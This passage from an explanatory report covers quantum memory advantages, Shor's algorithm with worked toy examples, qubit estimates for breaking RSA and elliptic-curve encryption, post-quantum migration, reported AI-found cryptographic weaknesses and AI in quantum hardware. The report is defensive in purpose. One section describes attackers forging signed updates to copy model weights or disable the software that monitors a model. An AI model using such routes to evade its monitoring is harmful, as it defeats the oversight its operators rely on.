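up to a constant factor. A quadratic speed-up is therefore useless here. Grover's algorithm has *Q*² ≈ *N* and *Q*_C ≈ *N*, so the bound on classical memory is a constant. The gap becomes exponential for problems such as comparing one list with the Fourier transform of another, where *Q* is constant and *Q*_C is almost *N*. Zhao and colleagues then showed that classification and dimension reduction can contain such problems in disguise.

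This proof is based on a limit to how much information a classical machine can retain, so extra computing time would not help the machine. It also needs no unproved conjecture, which is rare for a quantum advantage. But the data table must be mostly zeros, the equations must be well-conditioned, and a new item must not lie too close to the boundary between the classes. For dimension reduction, the user also needs a rough first guess at the main direction. The proof of the classical limit uses specially constructed data. The limit applies to any classical method that must work on all data meeting these conditions, but a method that only has to work on real film reviews might need much less memory.

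### Film reviews and RNA

Zhao and colleagues estimated the practical saving using reviews from the Internet Movie Database and measurements of gene activity in 68,000 human blood cells. They estimated that fewer than 60 logical qubits would be enough for either dataset. Classical methods that store the whole table needed about a million times as many units of memory, and classical streaming methods about ten thousand times as many for the same accuracy.

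So few qubits are enough because the number needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the data. By their formula, classification with a table of *N* reviews and *D* words, with at most *s* nonzero entries in any row or column, takes about 2 log₂(*N* + 2*D*) + log₂(*s* + 1) + 3 qubits, with each logarithm rounded up. For 50,000 reviews, 100,000 words and an *s* of 20,000, that is 36 + 15 + 3 = 54 qubits. Doubling both the number of reviews and the number of words adds only two or three more.

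In these simulations, Zhao and colleagues calculated the exact solution classically and used its accuracy as the quantum result, because the quantum circuits were too large to simulate and the algorithm provably converges to that solution. This is a legitimate way to show how accurate the method eventually becomes, but it does not show how long the method takes to run or how hardware errors affect it. In the current abstract, Zhao and colleagues write that the simulations "provide evidence" for the advantage, while the version on Google's research site uses the word "validate" instead.

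The team compared the quantum method with a reasonable but not exhaustive set of classical methods. Besides methods that merge words at random to save memory, they tried two that learn which words matter most. These two raised accuracy by up to seven percentage points at intermediate sizes, but still needed far more memory than the quantum method to match its accuracy. The team left methods designed for particular data sets to future work. *Quantum Computing for Network Security Classification* gives one reason to test them. When the program in that study discarded rare features aggressively, the classical streaming method needed very little memory, and sketching no longer had the advantage in every comparison.

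### Reading the memory uses it up

Earlier quantum memory advantages often depended on the order of the data. *Four Ways to Stream* (Voronova, 2026) describes a standard example. A string of *n* bits arrives first, followed by claims about whether particular pairs of bits are equal. Either all the claims are true or all are false. A classical program needs about √*n* bits of memory to have a good chance of checking a claim, while a quantum computer needs only about log *n* qubits. But if the bits and claims arrive in random order, the classical program can store the first claim and wait for its two bits, and the quantum advantage disappears. Zhao and colleagues assume random samples, so this objection does not apply to their result.

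A more lasting limitation is that measuring a quantum state to answer one question destroys it. Voronova considered a related problem in which the computer must report whether a requested pair of bits in a string are equal. She proved that answering *m* such requests from any single stored state takes a number of qubits at least proportional to *m*, for *m* up to about the square root of the string's length. A small quantum memory can answer more questions only if new data keep arriving, so that it can rebuild its state. In one problem she designed, rebuilding works so well that a quantum memory receiving data in random order needs exponentially less space than either a classical memory or a quantum memory that receives all the data first.

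Sketching has the same limitation. The estimate of under 60 qubits is for classifying a single new item, and each further item takes another pass over fresh samples. Zhao and colleagues also offer an alternative that uses repeated measurements to build a small classical model, which can classify any number of sparse items. This takes more work at the start but avoids rebuilding the quantum state for every prediction.

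### Less memory, but not less time

Sketching doesn't make learning faster for anyone who can store the data. Loading the data takes at least one step per sample. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical computer with enough memory has a comparable running time, and may be faster in practice because its operations are quicker. An error-corrected quantum machine running at the 5,700 operations a second assumed earlier would take almost seven months to load the 10¹¹ samples in the example, even at one operation per sample.

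A sample will probably take many more operations than that. In *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, Markidis (2026) compiled circuits for a small task, matching DNA sequences by the short strings they contain. On nine qubits, 1,024 samples took about a million two-qubit gates, roughly a thousand per sample. Combining repeated updates to the same entry reduced the total to 398,000 at best. A better compiler could probably reduce it much further, and Zhao and colleagues point out that many of the updates could run in parallel. But IBM's planned Starling computer is designed to run only 10⁸ operations in total. Its 200 logical qubits would be more than enough for the film reviews, but it would run out of operations long before processing 10¹¹ samples.

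In a larger simulated test by Markidis with 32 DNA sequences, 8,192 samples were enough to find a related sequence 99% of the time, although the sequences contained 16,288 short strings in total. Some tasks may therefore need far fewer samples than an accurate oracle would. However, the quantum state has to survive while samples arrive and control the next operations, which current quantum computing services generally don't support. Markidis instead collected the samples on a classical computer and compiled the circuits in advance, but this gives up the guaranteed saving in memory.

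Even a large relative saving in memory can be small in absolute terms. Ten thousand times 60 units is 600,000 numbers, or 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each. A million times 60 units is 60 million numbers, or 240 megabytes, about 0.3% of the 80 gigabytes on one H100 GPU. A linear classifier with a trillion features would need four terabytes, the combined memory of 50 such GPUs, which a data centre can easily provide. Anyone wanting to misuse a classifier could rent that much memory for far less than an error-corrected quantum computer would cost.

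AI developers run short of memory mostly because they have to store the weights and intermediate results of very large neural networks, which sketching doesn't compress. In the Quantum Frontiers post *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, Zhao writes that the results "do not yet imply immediate utility" for today's generative AI, including large language models. Zhao also writes that 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine built from every atom in the observable universe, but that this would take data sets and processing times on the scale of the universe.

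The most plausible uses are in experiments that produce more data than anyone can store. Zhao's example is the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, which generates petabytes of data an hour and keeps perhaps one event in 100,000. A quantum computer could help there only if it processed the data as fast as it arrived. One petabyte an hour is about 280 gigabytes a second, while Google's Willow, the fastest machine in the benchmark described earlier, performs 20 million operations a second without error correction.

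## Breaking encryption with a quantum computer

Code-breaking avoids the two problems that defeat most proposals for training AI on a quantum computer. The input is a single number of a few hundred or a few thousand bits, so loading it takes almost no time, and the answer is just as short. The speed-up is also much larger than quadratic. A known quantum algorithm could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic, and its advantage remains after counting the time to load the input and read the answer. The danger depends on when somebody builds a large enough quantum computer and whether defenders have replaced the encryption by then.

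### Public keys, private keys and signatures

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a user's public key, but only the owner of the matching private key can decrypt it. In RSA, one of the most widely used systems, the main part of the public key is a number *N* that the owner made by multiplying two secret primes.

A toy version has *N* = 15 and an encryption exponent of 3. To send the number 7, the sender calculates 7³ = 343, divides by 15 and transmits the remainder, 13. The owner knows that 15 = 3 × 5 and works out (3 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 8. The private key is a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 8, such as 11. Dividing 13¹¹ by 15 leaves a remainder of 7, the original message. Anybody who can factor *N* can find the private key in the same way. A real *N* usually has at least 2,048 bits, or 617 digits, and no known classical method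 can factor a number of that size in a reasonable time.

Signatures use the keys in the opposite order. The owner applies the private key to a document, and anyone can check the result with the public key. Browsers rely on signatures to confirm that they have reached the right website, and computers rely on them to confirm that a software update comes from its manufacturer.

### Factoring 15 with Shor's algorithm

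Shor's algorithm factors a number by finding a period. To factor 15, for example, it can use 7, which shares no factor with 15. Dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the period is 4. Because 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 1, 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15, and it equals (7² − 1)(7² + 1). Since 7² leaves a remainder of 4, these two factors leave remainders of 3 and 5, so neither is a multiple of 15. Their product is, so each must share a prime with 15. Euclid's algorithm for finding common divisors then gives 3 and 5.

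Some starting numbers fail. For example, the powers of 14 have period 2, but 14 + 1 is a multiple of 15, so the last step does not factor 15. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a random choice works at least half the time for an RSA number.

A classical computer can carry out every step quickly except finding the period, which for a 2,048-bit *N* may have hundreds of digits. A quantum computer could find the period in the small example with four qubits for the exponent:

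1. Put the four qubits into an equal superposition of the exponents 0 to 15.
2. In a second register, calculate the remainder of 7 raised to that exponent. The remainders run 1, 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13 and so on.
3. Measure the second register. If the result is 4, only the exponents 2, 6, 10 and 14 remain, each with amplitude 1/2.
4. Apply a Fourier transform to the first register and measure it.

Measuring the exponents after step 3 would be useless, because each run starts from a different random point and yields only one exponent. The Fourier transform removes the dependence on the starting point. It makes the amplitude of each number *c* a sum of four contributions, each rotated by *c* quarter-turns from the one before. For *c* = 1, they point in four different directions and cancel. For *c* = 0, 4, 8 and 12, they all point the same way, so a measurement gives one of these four numbers,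 each with probability 1/4. Dividing the result by 16 gives 1/4 for a result of 4 and 3/4 for a result of 12, and the denominator of both fractions is the period. Results of 0 and 8 don't give the period, so half of the runs succeed.

When *N* is large, the measured fraction is only close to a multiple of one over the period. Shor's original method therefore uses about twice as many exponent qubits as *N* has bits, which is enough to identify the exact fraction. The number of steps grows roughly as the cube of the key length, so a key twice as long takes only about eight times as many steps to break. This makes longer RSA keys a poor defence.

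### Why elliptic-curve systems fall too

Elliptic-curve systems use the points of a curve such as *y*² = *x*³ + 7, where all arithmetic is modulo a 256-bit prime. A fixed rule adds two points to give a third. The key's owner chooses a secret number *d* and publishes the point *Q* = *dG*, the sum of *d* copies of a standard point *G*. Computing *Q* from *d* is easy, but recovering *d* from *Q* with the best known classical attacks takes time that grows exponentially with the key length.

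*How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a quantum computer finds *d*. The computer holds two numbers, *a* and *b*, in superposition and calculates *aG* − *bQ*. Since *Q* = *dG*, the result is (*a* − *bd*)*G*, which stays the same when *a* rises by *d* and *b* by 1. On a toy curve with seven points and *d* = 3, the pairs (0, 0), (3, 1), (6, 2) and (2, 3) all give the same point. A Fourier transform reveals this two-dimensional period.

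Engineers like elliptic curves because a 256-bit key resists classical attacks about as well as an RSA key almost ten times as long. The short key is a weakness against a quantum computer, which needs fewer operations to break it than to break the RSA key.

### Symmetric encryption

In symmetric encryption, both sides share one secret key. The usual system, AES, has no known period for Shor's algorithm to find, so the best general quantum attack is a Grover search through the keys. For a 128-bit key, that takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ tests, one after another. At a million tests a second, which is unrealistically fast, one machine would need 460,000 years, and a million machines would still need 460. A 256-bit key would take about 2.7 × 10³⁸ tests. AES-256 is on the US National Security Agency's list of quantum-resistant algorithms (Stern, 2026).

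Two computers that don't already share an AES key usually use public-key methods to agree on one. An attacker who breaks the public-key method gets the AES key without having to search for it.

### How many qubits an attack needs

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits. It assumed superconducting qubits on a flat grid, each linked only to its nearest neighbours, with one error per thousand operations and a round of error checks every microsecond. Under the same assumptions, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) reduced the estimate to about 900,000.

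Most of the saving comes from the arithmetic. The machine calculates a 2,048-bit number's remainders after division by thousands of small primes, one prime at a time, instead of holding the whole number. (For example, 99 is the only number below 221 that leaves remainders of 8 and 14 when divided by 13 and 17.) It combines the remainders into a 33-bit running total, an approximation accurate enough to find the period. This reduces the logical qubits from about 6,200 to 1,400. Most of them are idle at any moment, and a denser code stores each idle one in 430 physical qubits instead of 1,352. Magic state cultivation, which Google later demonstrated on Willow, saves more space. These savings lengthen the attack from eight hours to five days.

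Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits tenfold again without different hardware, and so far that judgement has held. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, shortened the attack to 2.7 days under Gidney's assumptions, but still needed nearly a million qubits. The much lower estimates of 2026 all assume other kinds of machine:

- Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, who work at the Australian company Iceberg Quantum, use denser error-correcting codes that need links between distant qubits.
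- Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, use atoms that lasers move around during the calculation. Most of the team work at Oratomic or the California Institute of Technology.
- Häner, Tripier and colleagues (2026), in *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days*, use trapped ions, like those their employer IonQ builds.
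- Pappalardo and colleagues, most of them at the French company Alice & Bob, use "cat qubits", superconducting circuits that very rarely flip between 0 and 1. Error correction then has to deal mainly with phase errors, which takes far fewer qubits.

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google employees, gives the main estimate for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography on the kind of hardware Gidney assumes.

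| Target and estimate | Physical qubits | Logical qubits | Time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RSA-2048** | | | | |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 6,200 | 8 hours | superconducting, neighbour links only |
| Gidney, 2025 | 900,000 | 1,400 | 5 days | the same |
| Sharma and Lau, 2026 | under 1 million | 1,450 | 2.7 days | the same |
| Webster and colleagues, 2026 | under 100,000 | – | 1 month | microsecond error checks, longer links |
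| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 102,000 | over 1,000 | 97 days | movable atoms |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | 22,593 | 1,433 | 3.1 days | cat qubits, almost no bit flips |
| **256-bit elliptic curve** | | | | |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | under 500,000 | 1,200 or 1,450 | 23 or 18 minutes | superconducting, neighbour links only |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 26,000 | over 1,000 | 10 days | movable atoms |
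| Häner and colleagues, 2026 | 19,397 | 1,457 | 26 days per attempt | trapped ions |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | 29,588 | 1,462 | 1 hour | cat qubits, almost no bit flips |

The lowest estimates depend on the least tested assumptions. The estimate by Pappalardo and colleagues assumes qubits that go about 100 years without a bit flip, far longer than any experiment has measured. If the qubits go only an hour without one, the estimate for RSA doubles to about 45,000. The 10,000-atom design in the title of the paper by Cain and colleagues would take roughly three years to break each elliptic-curve key. Cain and colleagues also extrapolate the error rates of their best codes, because errors that rare are too hard to simulate. IonQ's machine might need several attempts to break a key. Quantum Computing Report gives a proven success chance of at least 40.7% per attempt, or 63.3% under common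 but unproved assumptions, so success would take 41 to 63 days on average.

Babbush and colleagues criticise the Pinnacle design because it connects each qubit to ten others and uses codes that nobody has simulated extensively. They think half a million simpler qubits would probably be easier to build. Google has an interest in that conclusion because it builds the simpler kind, but the engineering objection is reasonable. For machines with slow, millisecond error checks, Webster and colleagues estimate that factoring in three months would take about a million qubits, even if errors were ten times rarer than Gidney assumes. Cain and colleagues estimate a tenth as many qubits for a similar running time. Both designs are careful, but their estimates differ so much that neither reliably indicates how many qubits an attacker will eventually need.

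### How close existing machines are

*Quantum Horizon* (2026) puts the largest machines at 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and the largest demonstrations at roughly 100 logical qubits. Laboratories have trapped 6,100 atoms at once, but without computing on them. Cain and colleagues' fastest design for breaking elliptic-curve encryption needs about four times as many atoms, and their fastest design for breaking RSA needs about 17 times as many.

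Reliability is further off. Gidney's method needs each logical qubit to fail about once in 10¹⁵ rounds of checks, while the best memory on Quantinuum's Helios fails about five times in a million. If each enlargement of the Helios code kept cutting errors twelvefold, nine more would reach Gidney's target, and each logical qubit would then need 937 physical qubits instead of 73. This estimate is only an extrapolation, and it covers storage, not computation.

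IBM's planned Starling would run 100 million operations, fairly close to the 90 million Toffoli gates that the smaller elliptic-curve attack needs, but it would have only a sixth of the logical qubits required. Pappalardo and colleagues propose an easier milestone, breaking an obsolete 512-bit version of the Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which needs 208 logical qubits and about five million Toffoli gates per run. Classical computers can already break this version, so doing it on a quantum computer would put nobody at new risk, but it would be a clear warning that a quantum computer can run the whole attack.

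Company plans and independent measurements point to very different dates for a machine that could break encryption. IonQ (2026) acknowledges in its September announcement of the trapped-ion estimate that no existing machine could run the attack, but links the result to its own hardware plans for 2028. The benchmark trend described earlier points to 2050 or later for tasks of this size. Gidney doesn't expect such a machine by 2030 but still wants the old systems phased out from that year, explaining, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow".

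The attack also keeps getting easier to carry out. Google withheld its elliptic-curve circuits and published only a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others confirm that the circuits exist without seeing them. About three months later, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) openly described circuits of 1,192 and 1,446 qubits, so secrecy may have delayed other researchers by a few months at most. In November, Guang and colleagues split the attack into 102 shorter runs, each with 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates. The total work rises almost ninefold, but each run is short enough to tolerate an error rate nearly four times as high.

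### Stored messages and forged signatures

An attacker can record encrypted traffic now, store it cheaply and decrypt it once a suitable machine exists. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* that, according to the US National Security Agency, adversaries already collect encrypted communications. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026), summarising a White House order from June, says more cautiously that foreign actors "may already be" doing so. Collecting the traffic needs no new technology, and better encryption later can't protect copies already taken.

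Defenders therefore need to replace their encryption well before the first code-breaking machine is built. If an organisation finishes replacing its encryption at the end of 2030, and its messages must stay secret for ten years, a machine built before 2041 could expose some of them. That timetable puts diplomatic files and medical records at risk, but not a password that changes next month.

Forged signatures are a separate danger because they let an attacker impersonate somebody. Recording old signatures doesn't help an attacker forge a website login later, since the forgery has to fool a computer that is checking signatures at the time. But a public key is often available for years, and once a large enough quantum computer exists, its owner can use the public key to calculate the private key and sign anything. Some devices have the key for checking signatures built into their hardware.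 If the owners can't replace that key, an ordinary update can't fix the problem, and an attacker could sign a false update that looks genuine.

If quantum computers are scarce, forging signatures is also a better use of them than decrypting recorded traffic. Each modern web connection normally creates a fresh key, so reading a thousand recorded connections may take a thousand attacks. A machine that needs ten days per key could break 36 keys a year, whereas Google's hypothetical machine could break more than 20,000. But breaking one manufacturer's signing key might open every device that trusts it, so even the slower machine would be dangerous.

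### What attackers could do to AI developers

Model weights are vulnerable when sent over a network. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes. If its developer had sent an unreleased copy between data centres over one connection that used an elliptic-curve key exchange, an eavesdropper could have recorded the traffic on a single disk and later decrypted it by breaking one key with a quantum computer.

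Quantum computers probably pose a modest risk to model weights sent today. The attacker needs access to the cable or a router along the way, and a model from 2026 may be badly out of date by the time anyone can decrypt it. The risk is greater for weights sent shortly before a quantum computer can break the encryption, or sent afterwards with old encryption. Developers also face risks from stolen passwords and dishonest employees, which can expose the weights without any code-breaking.

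Forged updates are more serious, because their value doesn't decline while the attacker waits. According to Babbush and colleagues, elliptic-curve signatures protect software, firmware and microcode updates, as well as the check of the operating system when a computer starts. Servers that run AI models depend on all of these. An attacker with a supplier's private key and a way to deliver a false update could install a program that copies the weights or disables the software that monitors the model.

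Administrators also use elliptic-curve keys to log in to cloud servers through a protocol called Secure Shell (SSH). The server stores the public half of the administrator's key. An attacker who obtained it could use a quantum computer to calculate the private half and log in as the administrator, unless the server required a second proof of identity or accepted connections only from a private network. These keys often stay in use for years, so even a slow quantum computer would be enough.

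In all three cases, the quantum computer gives an attacker access to an existing AI system but doesn't make the system more capable.

### Replacing the old encryption

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers, so defenders don't need quantum machines. The main US standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In a simplified version, the private key is a list of numbers, and the public key is a set of equations about them in which every answer is slightly wrong. School algebra can solve such equations when they are exact, but it fails when the answers contain small errors, and nobody has found a hidden period for Shor's algorithm to exploit. For signing software, the National Security Agency also approves LMS and XMSS, which rely on hash functions (one-way scrambling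 functions) instead of lattices.

Nobody has proved that a fast quantum attack on lattices is impossible. Pappalardo and colleagues ask researchers to study such attacks as intensively as they have studied Shor's algorithm. In the meantime, they recommend hybrid systems, which combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both.

Before June 2026, US federal agencies had a 2035 deadline to abandon the vulnerable methods, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography*. An executive order that month brought the deadline forward for "high-value assets" and "high-impact systems". Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026) reports that these must switch to post-quantum key establishment by 31 December 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. The earlier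 date for key establishment makes sense because stored messages are already at risk. The White House budget office's memorandum *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (OMB, 2026) explains how agencies should carry out the faster move, but it excludes national security systems.

Those systems follow a separate schedule, CNSA 2.0, which requires new purchases to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency urged their operators to move faster (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The new development was that AI companies had found weaknesses in some current cryptography. No quantum computer had broken anything, so *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) is misleading when it explains the notice by saying that quantum computing has arrived. US, British and Australian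 agencies and eight technology companies joined the call (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

The move to post-quantum encryption has begun but is uneven. Post-quantum methods already protect some internet traffic, according to Babbush and colleagues, and a few blockchains have tested them. Coleman (2026) writes in *AI is Building the Quantum Machine That Will Hack Your Bank Account* that Google has set itself a 2029 deadline. Coleman also cites an industry survey in which 91% of businesses had no plan, but the post is an opinion piece and gives no details of the survey, so that percentage is weak evidence.

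AI developers have some of the earliest deadlines. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI promised to move their systems to quantum-resistant encryption in the first half of 2027, and critical ones sooner. They had planned to take several more years, so at least some of their systems still depend on older encryption. Hardware could take longer to change than software. The National Security Agency warns that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later, and a data centre that buys it now could still be using it when the first quantum computer able to break encryption appears.

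## How AI changes code-breaking and the building of quantum computers

In December 2026 the US government and two AI companies announced that AI models running on ordinary hardware had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. For decades, researchers had expected the first serious threat to the internet's public-key encryption to come from a quantum computer. AI also helps engineers build quantum computers, which could make a quantum attack possible sooner.

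### The announcements of December 2026

At the start of the week, on 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Many people later confused this separate finding with the main one. The company wrote that the work had no practical consequences for today's systems but did lower its "long-term confidence in structured lattices" (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that the work did not threaten post-quantum cryptography (Woollacott, 2026).

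On 2 December, three US agencies said in the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that American developers of "super intelligence", their term for advanced AI, had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA) also issued its own notice that day, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The NSA described the discoveries as a threat "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing" but did not name the affected systems.

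The next day, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse declined to say which algorithms it affected or whether it involved quantum computers. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

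On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had made the discoveries. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and the lasting fix is to switch to a different algorithm.

| Question | Public answer by 5 December |
|---|---|
| Which algorithms are affected? | Withheld, except that they protect parts of the internet today |
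| How much easier does an attack become? | Withheld, except that the public faces no immediate threat |
| Does an attack need a quantum computer? | Not stated |
| How and exactly when did the companies find the weaknesses? | Withheld |
| Are the US post-quantum standards affected? | No |
| Is this the same as Anthropic's lattice research? | No |

The companies provided the answer about the post-quantum standards. The US standards body, NIST (2026), had said on 3 December that it "remains confident" in those standards, but only after mentioning the research Anthropic had reported. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) points out that the research mentioned seems to be the published lattice work, not the secret findings. The NSA's guidance supports the companies' answer, since the agency tells operators to move to the lattice-based standards faster.

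### What a "weakness" could mean

Cryptographers often call a system broken when an attack takes fewer steps than the system was designed to require, even if nobody could carry out the attack. The best publicly known classical attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. The table shows how long an attacker performing 10¹⁵ steps a second would need if a better method reduced the number of steps.

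| Steps needed | Time |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ (the accepted figure) | about 10 million billion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 40 million years |
| 2⁸⁰ | 38 years |
| 2⁷⁰ | two weeks |

A cryptographer could call any of the last three rows a break, but only the last would let this attacker read messages soon after collecting them. The official statements are compatible with a wide range of outcomes. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The companies issued their statement two days later, but it doesn't show how practical an attack is either.

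Outsiders have focused on P-256, a 256-bit elliptic curve that much of the internet uses. The NSA told operators to check for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, and suggested that larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, might serve as a stopgap. Valsorda (2026) infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. This inference makes technical sense because a quantum computer would need only about three times as many operations to break a 384-bit curve as a 256-bit one, so preferring the larger curve helps much more against a classical attack than against a quantum one.

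However, the NSA's list may simply repeat old policy. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that the agency usually recommends only one algorithm from each family, so an algorithm missing from the approved list isn't necessarily insecure. None of the methods the NSA told operators to remove had been approved for national security systems.

There is some second-hand support for Valsorda's reading. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, however, thinks people are reading too much into the notices. A classical attack on 256-bit curves is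 the most plausible guess, but *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) acknowledges that no public paper describes one.

### A quantum threat without a quantum computer

AI has therefore at least partly caused a harm that people had long expected from quantum computers. The companies have confirmed that AI found the weaknesses but not that an ordinary computer can exploit them, although the NSA's wording suggests a danger separate from quantum computing.

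A code-breaking method that runs on an ordinary computer would give less warning than a quantum attack. A quantum code-breaker would be a large and scarce machine, and outsiders could follow at least some of the progress towards it for years. A mathematical method can be copied in seconds and run on rented hardware. Others may also find it independently. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, though perhaps not the same ones, and developers with similar models could probably make comparable discoveries. An early classical attack would also expose the encrypted traffic that adversaries have been storing in the hope of decrypting it with a quantum computer.

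The defence is largely the same in both cases, so organisations that prepared for a quantum computer are better protected against this discovery too, even if they doubted one would arrive soon. Whitehouse says that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic.

AI could still find a practical attack on lattice-based cryptography. Valsorda takes some comfort from Anthropic's November paper, because it shows that the companies are examining lattices and presumably reveals the best attack they have found. The paper is reasonable evidence about what current models can do, but not about what much stronger ones could do.

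### Decoding errors

AI's contribution to quantum hardware is better documented than the secret findings, and less dramatic. *Quantum computing and artificial intelligence* (Acampora, Ambainis and colleagues, 2025; updated December 2026), a review by about 40 researchers, nearly all in Europe, describes uses of AI at almost every stage of building and running a quantum computer.

The most developed use of AI in building quantum computers is in decoders, the programs that infer errors from failed checks. A standard decoder looks for the most probable explanation, but it needs an accurate model of the machine's noise. Suppose two checks fail, and the only cause in the decoder's model is two separate faults, each with a probability of 1%, which occur together once in 10,000 runs. If interference between neighbouring qubits causes the same pattern once in 1,000 runs, it is ten times as likely,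 but the decoder chooses the wrong correction because its model leaves interference out. A neural network can learn such patterns by training on simulated errors and then on data from the actual machine.

Google's AlphaQubit, which Bausch and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, showed that this works. On data from Google's older Sycamore chip, it made about 30% fewer errors than a fast standard decoder and 6% fewer than a very accurate but slow one. But AlphaQubit was too slow to use during a calculation, because a superconducting quantum computer produces a new round of checks about every microsecond. A decoder that needs two microseconds per round is a second behind after two seconds, and operations that depend on its output have to wait longer and longer.

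AlphaQubit 2, which Senior and colleagues announced in December 2025, largely solved the speed problem for moderate code sizes. It decoded the surface code, the most widely studied error-correcting code, in under a microsecond per round at distances up to 11, and more accurately than the leading real-time decoders. Craig Gidney's 2025 design for breaking RSA uses distance 25, so the decoder would have to handle much larger codes. According to Acampora and colleagues, neural decoders must also track slow changes in the hardware and handle operations on logical qubits without losing accuracy.

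Better decoding can reduce the number of qubits needed, but usually not by a large factor. A surface code of distance *d* uses 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits. Suppose each increase of *d* by two cuts errors tenfold, and the target is one error in 10¹⁵ rounds. The code then needs distance 29, or 1,681 qubits, by the formula given earlier and ignoring its constant factor. If a better decoder cuts errors twelvefold at each step instead, the code needs only distance 27, or 1,457 qubits, which is 13% fewer.

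### Compiling shorter circuits

A compiler translates an algorithm into the operations a particular machine can perform. It chooses which physical qubits to use, moves information between qubits that aren't connected, and removes unnecessary operations. Finding the shortest possible circuit, or sequence of operations, is usually too hard, so compilers rely on rules of thumb. AI developers often treat the task as a game. A program makes moves, such as adding an operation or changing a route, and earns a higher score for a shorter circuit. Through repeated play, it learns which moves tend to shorten the circuit.

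AlphaTensor-Quantum, which Ruiz and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, plays such a game to reduce the number of resource-intensive T gates. On its own, it found a method for multiplication in finite fields that resembles Anatoly Karatsuba's. To multiply *a* + *bx* by *c* + *dx*, the obvious method calculates the four products *ac*, *ad*, *bc* and *bd*. Karatsuba's method calculates only *ac*, *bd* and (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*), then subtracts the first two from the third to get *ad* + *bc*. Applying this repeatedly to eight-bit inputs reduces 64 one-bit multiplications to 27, each of which would take a Toffoli gate, also resource-intensive, on a quantum computer.

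For arithmetic used in Shor's algorithm, AlphaTensor-Quantum only matched the best human designs. Rediscovering them was impressive, but the benefit was that it saved researchers time. An automatic compiler can repeat the work for every new machine and algorithm, which would otherwise take experts many hours.

### Calibration

The pulses that control a qubit need frequent adjustment because the hardware drifts. Stopping for recalibration is a nuisance today and would be a serious problem in a calculation lasting five days.

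In 2025, Sivak and colleagues at Google tested a way to recalibrate a quantum computer during error correction. A reinforcement-learning program made small changes to the control settings and kept those that made the error-correction checks fail less often. The team thus used the checks both to correct errors and to prevent new ones. When the team deliberately made the settings drift, the logical error rate was 3.5 times as stable with the program as without it.

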